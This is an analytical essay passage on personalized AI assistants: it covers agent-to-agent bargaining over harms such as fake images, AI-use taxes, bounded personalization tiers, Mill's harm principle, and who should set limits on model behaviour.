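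The first two rows illustrate Coase's result. In both, the user doesn't make the image and the total is the same. But the target is 6.5 worse off in the first row than in the second, and all they get in return is being left alone.

In the third row, the target can't afford the price. The user turns down the offer of 2 and makes the image, so the outcome is no longer even efficient. Even an agent provided for free that negotiated well for the target would fail. If the target holds the right, a poor target is still protected, although poverty may make a low offer harder to refuse.

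Bargaining also gives malice the same weight as any other motive. The user might value the image at 3 out of sadism or because a gossip site would pay that much for it, and the target would have to match the 3 either way. If four sadists would each gain 3 from the image and they hold the right to make it, the target would have to pay them at least 12 in total to stop it. The image would cause the target a loss of only 10, so the target would do better to put up with it. Adding up everyone's utility without laundering gives the same result. If the target holds the right, the sadists can offer up to 12 between them, but the target is free to refuse.

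### Paying for threats

Suppose a user gets nothing from the image and would not otherwise make it. If users are entitled to make such images and targets can pay to stop them, this user has a reason to threaten to make it. The target would still lose 10, so splitting the difference gives the user 5. Crueler threats earn more, since the same rule gives the user 10 if the target would lose 20.

In Coase's cattle example, the rancher keeps cattle for beef, and the damage is a by-product. But once farmers pay to prevent damage, someone could buy a few cows just to let them wander. Krier's suggestion in the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, that a local curfew could determine who pays for noise, creates the same incentive. After 11 p.m., the person making the noise would have to pay, but before then, a neighbor who wants quiet would have to buy it. Someone who doesn't like music could therefore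 profit in the early evening by owning loud speakers and charging neighbors for quiet.

Inexpensive assistants make this worse by reducing the effort each threat takes. Suppose one target in 20 pays 5, so each threat brings in 0.25 on average. If finding a target, making a convincing sample and writing the demand takes effort worth 1, nobody will do it for profit. If an assistant reduces that effort to 0.1, each threat makes an average profit of 0.15, and the user can send thousands.

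Someone who gains nothing from the image might not carry out the threat, so a sensible target might refuse to pay. But the technology that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. A user could instruct an agent to publish automatically unless the money arrives by noon, or build a reputation for always carrying out threats. A target could respond with an assistant that is publicly committed never to pay. This would discourage people who only want money, but a user who gains 3 from the image would still make it.

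Krier's essay discusses holdouts who demand a "ransom", but not people who create a harm so that they can be paid to stop it. He would presumably leave outright blackmail to the criminal law, which he places outside all bargaining. That is reasonable, but lawmakers would have to distinguish a threat from a hard bargain. A customer who tells a dishonest builder "refund me or I'll publish an honest review" is also asking for money not to do something harmful. Whether that is legitimate depends on what the customer was already entitled to do.

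### Who starts with the right

Krier acknowledges that the starting entitlement is a "normative, collective choice" that agents can't eliminate. He proposes starting with the rights that centuries of law have established and changing them through democratic politics, which he hopes agents will make more responsive.

The case for personal models began with the claim that nobody needs to combine one person's preferences with another's. Krier concedes that people still have to do this when they decide who has the right to quiet, clean air or the use of a person's face. They may have to make these social choices less often, because one decision about a right can settle thousands of disputes whose details a legislature could never have foreseen.

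Existing law won't always supply the starting point for bargaining. In the interview, Benzell brought up an office neighbor who smells bad and asked who should have to pay whom. Krier called the question highly political. He favored the neighbor's freedom because he thought a smell does no harm, but both hosts immediately disagreed. The boundaries of new rights over voices, likenesses and attention are unlikely to be obvious either.

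Krier also thinks that some things should never have a price. He rules out bargaining with a person who intends to release a pathogen, and he regards preventing such attacks as the state's first duty. The reason is economic as well as moral, because making people pay for the harm they do can deter them only if they could pay, and nobody could compensate millions of victims. In the interview he sets a milder limit, saying that reciprocity and being a good neighbor are worth preserving and that not every part of life should become a transaction.

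### What agents would do to markets

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, take a more cautious view of the same technology. They agree that agents can cheaply learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance. Human negotiators get tired and want to finish, whereas an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can hold many negotiations at once and begin them months earlier. Agents could also help people work out what they want, which would make it practical to use matching methods that require each person to rank thousands of options.

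But people who each gain by using an agent may all end up worse off, as when employers receive more applications than they can handle. Easier communication helps people negotiate a solution to this problem, but it also causes the problem. A commenter at the Cosmos Institute argues against Krier that some friction is useful, because the effort of applying for a job shows that the applicant is serious. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by restoring some friction, for instance by charging people to post.

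Shahidi and colleagues also warn that a platform may supply the agent and steer it toward the platform's own interests. That would be a problem for someone trying to stop a harmful post that earns the platform money. One person can also create many fake identities, which agents make harder to detect. This is a serious weakness in any scheme that pays everyone affected by a truck or a factory, because people could collect payments for residents who don't exist. They discuss digital identity systems as a remedy and conclude that the overall effect of agents on welfare remains an open empirical question.

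Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, want a mediator to step in when people choose their agents, before bargaining starts. In one example, two parties negotiating a contract can each use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its position. Without a mediator, both choose the cheap model, the second party adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If both used the expensive model and the second party didn't add the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23, respectively.

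A platform that hosts the negotiation could ban the tool. Both parties would still choose cheap models, but they would get 4.62 and 3.85, raising the total from 7.80 to 8.47. The second party would be slightly worse off, so even this small intervention requires weighing one party's gain against the other's loss.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used recorded negotiations between 13 language models. Limiting both sides to one company's models, excluding an outdated one, raised their combined payoff by about 11 percent. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for people who followed the advice, raised it by about 30 percent. These figures include only the two bargainers' payoffs. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can affect outsiders and suggest including them as players. This is possible only if the mediator knows who the outsiders are.

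### Taxing AI use

Pigou's original remedy needs no bargaining, because the government works out what an activity costs other people and charges that amount. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider how this might apply to AI. Governments could tax data centers' electricity use, purchases of computing power, or the use of AI services, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process). Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on data centers' electricity use, apparently the first in the United States.

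A tax on use could work well against crowding. Suppose a careful applicant sends 5 applications and one who floods sends 300. With a tax of 0.004 per application, the first pays 0.02 and the second pays 1.2. Flooding would gain an applicant 1 but add 1.18 in tax, so both applicants hold back. Unlike a ban, the tax still lets an unusual applicant apply everywhere if they would gain much more than 1 by doing so.

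The same tax would not stop the fake image. Even if making the image used a hundred times as much computing power as an application, the tax would be 0.4, less than the user's gain of 3. A tax high enough to stop the image would also stop people from making birthday cards, because the harm depends on what the picture shows and who sees it, not on how much computing power it takes.

The government could try to tax the harm directly. If it correctly charged 10 for the image, this user wouldn't make it. If it underestimated the harm and charged 2, the user would pay, keep a gain of 1 and leave the target with the full loss. Faivre and Cen point out that the revenue doesn't automatically go to the people harmed. Even a correct tax would let a gossip site that gains 12 go ahead without asking the target, whereas a target who held the right could refuse any offer.

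Most of the harms that Faivre and Cen list are hard to measure. Utilities already meter data centers' electricity and water, but it is hard to say how much of either is for AI. The damage from misinformation is spread thinly and hard to trace to particular outputs. Losses of privacy are hard to value, and the people affected may be hard to identify. Faivre and Cen add that pricing privacy violations and discrimination may be wrong in principle, because it suggests that some violation is acceptable as long as somebody pays. They support carefully targeted taxes alongside other rules.

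### Which spillovers suit bargaining

Bargaining suits conflicts between a few people who know about each other, agree on who holds which right and can afford to pay. Disputes over noise, parking, shared thermostats and deliveries on a quiet street often meet these conditions. Peter and Lucy's swap also fits, provided that nobody else has a say in it. The harm in these cases is usually modest and reversible, and people who deal with each other every week have little to gain by cheating. Krier's proposal looks better than a uniform rule for such conflicts, and personal models would help agents estimate how much their users mind the harm.

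Bargaining works badly when the people it harms can't take part. In the earlier example, an honest review of a dishonest builder gives the customer 3, costs the builder 10 and saves future customers 15, so publishing it is worth 8 overall. But the customer and the builder can both gain if the builder pays the customer 6.5 to suppress it. The two assistants would bargain perfectly and serve both users well. Future customers would never learn what they had lost, and they can't make a counteroffer because nobody knows yet who they are.

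Very small losses are hard to bargain over even when we can list everyone who bears them. Suppose a convincing fake photograph is worth 3 to its maker and slightly weakens 100,000 people's trust in photographs, a loss of 0.0001 each. The total loss is 10, so the maker should stop. But if negotiating costs each person's agent even 0.001, that is ten times the person's loss, and the negotiations would cost 100 in total. Krier suggests that agents could combine by neighborhood or city for large problems. Somebody would then have to decide what the group's agent should ask for and how to divide the money.

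Finally, some people will have no agent because they are too young, don't want one or have never heard of the system. Offering agents for free would help only those who accept them. In the interview, Fradkin says that agents will need to deal with people who aren't using one. For example, if an assistant wants to record a conversation and gets no reply from the other person's agent, it has to treat the silence as either consent or refusal. Treating it as consent leaves people without agents unprotected, while treating it as refusal gives them a veto they may not know they have. The assistants can't negotiate this default with the people it affects, so someone has to set it in advance.

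## Fixed limits on what can be personalized

One way to set such defaults is to make them the same for everybody. For example, no assistant would record a person without their consent, even if its user wanted it to. Gârbacea calls this approach bounded personalization. The developer adapts the model to each user, but only within limits that no user can change.

Such limits could rescue much of the argument for personal models. Let P be the set of behaviors that the limits permit, and suppose each user gets the behavior in P that scores highest on their personal reward model. Suppose also that, as long as everybody's model stays within P, each person cares only about what their own model does. Premise 3 then holds for the remaining choices, so giving each user their favorite from P is at least as good for everyone as any other way of assigning behaviors from P. But P is hard to choose, because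 users can still harm other people if it is too large, and it may contain very little if it is restricted to behavior that nobody else could possibly mind.

### Versions of the rule

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, sort limits into three tiers by who sets them:

- Immutable restrictions cover content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. The company that provides the model must block it.
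- Optional restrictions and requirements reflect the values of that company, or of another company that builds an application on the model.
- Tailored requirements are the user's own wishes.

No tier can override the one above it. A requirement is something the assistant must do, such as presenting several viewpoints on whether to legalize cannabis.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) keep this structure in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* and stress that the middle tier will vary between developers. One might let users have a far-left or far-right model, while another might permit only centrist positions.

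Krier compares his similar scheme to nested dolls, with the law on the outside, the provider's rules inside it and the user at the center. He expects competition to keep providers from being too strict, because dissatisfied users can leave. That competition doesn't protect the target of a humiliating fake image, who isn't a customer. If nine providers refuse to make the image and a tenth agrees, the user will go to the tenth. Only the law applies to all ten, and even that is hard to enforce against someone who runs an openly released model on their own computer.

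Gârbacea sorts model behavior by its effects. Style, tone and level of detail mainly affect the user, so users may set them freely. Value-laden topics, sensitive content and vulnerable users need safeguards, such as telling people how the model has adapted to them and letting them correct it. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and limits on content that harms third parties must be the same for every user.

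Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a simpler version in an interview with podcast host Lex Fridman, excerpted in Kowatek's *OpenAI's impossible truth and bias dilemmas*. He said that society would have to agree on "very broad bounds" and that users should get more personalized control. This leaves open what belongs in the bounds. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, since they give no principle, except for illegal content, for deciding which limit belongs in which tier. Gârbacea's distinction between internal and external effects is the only general test among these proposals.

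### The harm principle

The distinction resembles John Stuart Mill's harm principle. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and never just for that person's own good. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the principle would permit personalization that harms no one else.

Gârbacea's rule is stricter than Mill's. It covers content that could harm the user as well as other people, and it doesn't let users opt out of factual accuracy. Someone who wants an assistant to treat horoscopes as fact may be harming only themselves, and Mill would have tried to persuade them and then left them alone. Mill also thought harm to others can justify interference by society but doesn't always. For example, a person who wins a job or passes a competitive examination gains from others' disappointment, but he saw no case for protecting the losers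 unless the winner used force or fraud.

However, Mill was writing about compulsion. A company that declines to write something isn't forcing anybody to do anything, so it can reasonably refuse for weaker reasons than a government would need. This argument is less convincing if people come to depend on assistants that only a few companies supply.

### Limits and motives

Laundering preferences would remove the sadist's reason for wanting a humiliating image, but not the gossip seller's. A rule against making humiliating images of real people stops both, and the developer doesn't have to work out why either of them wants one. It still allows a private revenge story, or an honest review that a cheated customer writes out of spite.

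A limit can also help when nobody is malicious. If every assistant could send at most 20 job applications a week, A and B would get 3 each instead of 2, and both would vote for the cap. The cap would have to bind every provider, or applicants would switch to an assistant without it. It would also stop the rare applicant with a very good reason to send more, while a tax would let that applicant through.

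Limits leave the motive in the reward model, where it still pushes the assistant toward whatever the rule permits. If the rule bars only the humiliating version of the sadist's image, training will favor the merely embarrassing one, and the target will still lose 5. A filter for malice would remove the sadist's incentive to do this, though not the seller's, so it makes sense to use both methods.

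Training a model on personal preferences can also weaken its limits by accident. Dong and colleagues found that fitting a reward model to harmless preferences could lower its safety scores, so developers need to test the limits again after personalizing a model. Gârbacea wants testers to look specifically for ways personalization could harm third parties.

### Four requests

Clear cases don't tell us much about where the line is, so here are four harder ones:

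| Request | Internal or external effects | Law, then provider | Mill's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cruel joke about a former partner, kept private | internal, but a sensitive subject | legal; the provider decides | allowed |
| a persuasive letter to a relative | the tone is internal, the purpose external | legal unless fraudulent; the provider decides | allowed if honest |
| one-sided political answers for one voter | allowed with safeguards | usually legal; a provider may require several viewpoints | unclear |
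| a harsh review of a competitor | one rule for everyone, but which? | legal unless false or deceptive; the provider decides | allowed if honest |

A joke about a former partner affects only the user as long as it stays private. The former partner might hate the idea of it, but Mill didn't count other people's distaste as harm. However, the assistant has to write the joke before anyone knows whether it will stay private. Suppose the joke benefits the user by 1 unit but would harm the former partner by 10 units if it reached them. If there is more than a 10 percent chance that it will, the expected harm is greater than the benefit.

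A developer could let the assistant write the joke but not post it, though the user could still copy and paste it. OpenAI's policy of letting users ask for a roast doesn't settle the matter either, because a user who asks to be roasted has consented, unlike the former partner.

Suppose the user wants a letter to persuade a brother to sell the house they inherited. Gârbacea's test gives conflicting answers, because tone and emphasis are the user's to choose but the letter is meant to change what the brother does. Mill's principle handles this case better, because he allowed people to affect others who consent freely and without being deceived. It would permit an honest argument but not a forged valuation of the house.

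A harder case is a letter that contains only true statements but plays on the brother's grief for their mother. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version leaves these red lines unchanged. A letter to one brother is certainly targeted, but whether it is manipulation depends on what counts as unfair persuasion. Knowing that the letter affects someone other than the user doesn't help us decide that.

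The new version of the Model Spec also says that a model may help a user consider whether they would regret sending an angry email, but must leave the decision to the user. This protects the brother only if the user would regret sending it.

Someone who chooses to get political answers that support only one side may affect other people through their vote, which Mill regarded as a form of power over others. Suppose balanced answers would lead one voter in 100 to switch sides, and one-sided answers would lead none to. Giving one voter one-sided answers would then have a 1 percent chance of preventing a switch. Giving them to a million voters would prevent 10,000 switches, which could decide a close election unless the switches in each direction would have canceled out.

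A rule about accuracy doesn't solve this, since an answer can be one-sided without containing a false statement. Gârbacea would allow some personalization here but would expose users to diverse viewpoints. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction, so the model shouldn't drift toward a user's politics because of hints. Personal reward models, however, learn mostly from hints. A voter who keeps choosing the more flattering of two political answers has never explicitly asked for bias. Under OpenAI's rule, a reward model shouldn't learn that preference, but the same voter could still get one-sided answers on request. A strict requirement to present several viewpoints would rule out one-sided answers even when the voter asks for them.

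Suppose a restaurant owner asks an assistant for a harsh review of the restaurant across the street. The review would affect a third party, so under Gârbacea's rule the assistant must treat every user alike. It could do that by helping every owner or by refusing every owner. Calling the rule "universal" means that users can't choose it, but doesn't specify what it should be.

Refusing every request that would leave someone worse off is a poor rule because it would block the honest review of the dishonest builder, which was worth 8 overall. Korinek and Balwit describe a different norm, that businesses may harm competitors within the law. Under that norm, whether the restaurant owner's review is acceptable depends on whether it is true and whether readers know who wrote it. The assistant has no first-hand knowledge of either restaurant and can't tell whether the owner will sign the review,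 so it may have to rely on the owner's word.

In all four cases, it is fairly easy to tell whether someone else might be affected. It is hard to decide which effects people are entitled to be protected from, and that question was also unresolved when assistants bargained over the fake image.

### The collective choice that remains

The main objection from critics of personal models is that somebody has to set the limits for everyone, so people must still combine their preferences. A, B and C no longer need to agree on how terse answers should be, but they could disagree about whether limits on political answers should be strict, moderate or loose. If their rankings of those limits formed a cycle, as their rankings of styles did, majority voting would fail again.

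Defenders of personalization can reply that it leaves much less to decide for everybody. Suppose the developer of a shared model must fix 20 yes-or-no features for all users, which makes about a million possible combinations. If 15 matter only to the user, personal models can vary those by user, and the developer must fix only the remaining five for everybody, which makes 32 combinations.

The remaining choice may also be easier. Limits can often be arranged from strict to loose, and many people probably like a limit less the further it is from their ideal. In that case, Duncan Black's result applies and majority voting produces no cycle. The result might not apply if some people dislike compromises. For example, someone might want a strict limit but prefer no limit to a moderate one that only their opponents know how to get around.

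A better reason for optimism is that limits can be justified using only the comparisons on which people broadly agree, which are all that Korinek and Balwit ask AI systems to respect. Most people would prefer no humiliating image to one made out of spite or for money. That agreement is enough to justify a limit on such images, even if people disagree about which of the two is worse.

Korinek and Balwit note that societies commonly protect such partial agreement through rights. A right guarantees people certain things and leaves many other choices open. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 disagreed about much else. People can also agree that a choice should be free without agreeing on how to make it. The survey answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyzed partly fit this pattern, since nobody who mentioned danger or fairness objected to protecting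 people from danger or discrimination.

The objection to limits based on broad agreement is that they leave the hardest disputes open to personalization, so each user's assistant settles them in that user's favor. Suppose a limit needs the support of 95 percent of people, and 90 percent want to ban one-sided political answers. The ban fails, and anyone who wants such answers gets them. The partial ranking doesn't determine what the assistant should do, but the assistant still has to do something, so it obeys its user. This favors the user over the people affected, though it might still be the right result.

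Korinek and Balwit partly accept this. They distinguish disagreements that people are content to leave to individual freedom from conflicts in which any choice will be contentious, which they assign to governance. They also note that larger groups usually agree on less. Humanity as a whole would therefore agree on fewer limits than a single country would. Separate limits for each country could be stricter, but a user in a permissive country can send an image to someone in a strict one.

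Counting features also makes the remaining choice look smaller than it is, because one question about political persuasion may matter more to people than fifteen about length, tone and format. Somebody also has to decide which features go on the private list, and Lucy and Peter would disagree about whether her explicit stories belong there.

I think the reply succeeds on a narrower point. No longer having to decide style collectively is a real improvement, since no third party can reasonably complain about how tersely someone else's assistant explains a tax rule. It also seems possible to set limits against the worst harms without settling everything else. But neither makes it easier to decide about the brother's letter or the voter's answers, which would have been just as difficult with a shared model.

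### Who could set the limits

Legislatures can bind every provider at once. Korinek and Balwit give the example of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, which established rights such as access to information and the right to be forgotten. Such rights can protect third parties because they cover the people described in data, whether or not those people are customers.

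The right to be forgotten is also easier to grant than to enforce. Kirk and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could exercise it against a model whose inner workings are so opaque. Legislation is slow, too. When they wrote in 2023, Britain's parliament still hadn't passed its bill to regulate social media, more than a decade after the first platforms appeared. Early versions of that bill separated illegal content from content that was "legal but harmful", so lawmakers had already faced the same difficulty of deciding what belongs in which tier.

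Developers can change limits faster. In the October 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI moved the rules on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference. Even so, it shows that a company can loosen a limit by editing a document. OpenAI says that any employee may propose changes to the Model Spec and that staff from across the company approve them. People outside the company can comment but have no vote.

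OpenAI doesn't claim that this is enough. Its *Our principles* calls for democratic processes, and not only AI labs, to make key decisions about AI. Yet OpenAI also says people can personalize ChatGPT within "broad, common-sense boundaries" set out in the company's own usage policies. If the boundaries were common sense, it would matter less who wrote them, but the four requests suggest that people soon reach cases that common sense doesn't settle.

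Public deliberation is the third possibility, and the one Gârbacea favors. On this view, people who disagree about values can still accept limits set through an open process whose result they can contest, as they often accept laws they voted against. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a modest step toward this. The company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and made some changes to it where they disagreed.

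Unlike feedback from users, a survey of the public can include people who never use AI. But a group that makes up 1 percent of the population would supply only about ten of 1,000 respondents, and general agreement with a long document is weak evidence of agreement with its most disputed lines. People who fill in a questionnaire alone also don't deliberate with others. The Thai villagers in Goodin's example changed their votes after a meeting.

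Altman has imagined an AI that would talk to each person for a couple of hours about their values and then admit that it can't "make everybody happy all the time" (Fortune, 2024). Its developers would know far more about people's values than any legislature ever has, but they would still need a rule for deciding whom to disappoint.
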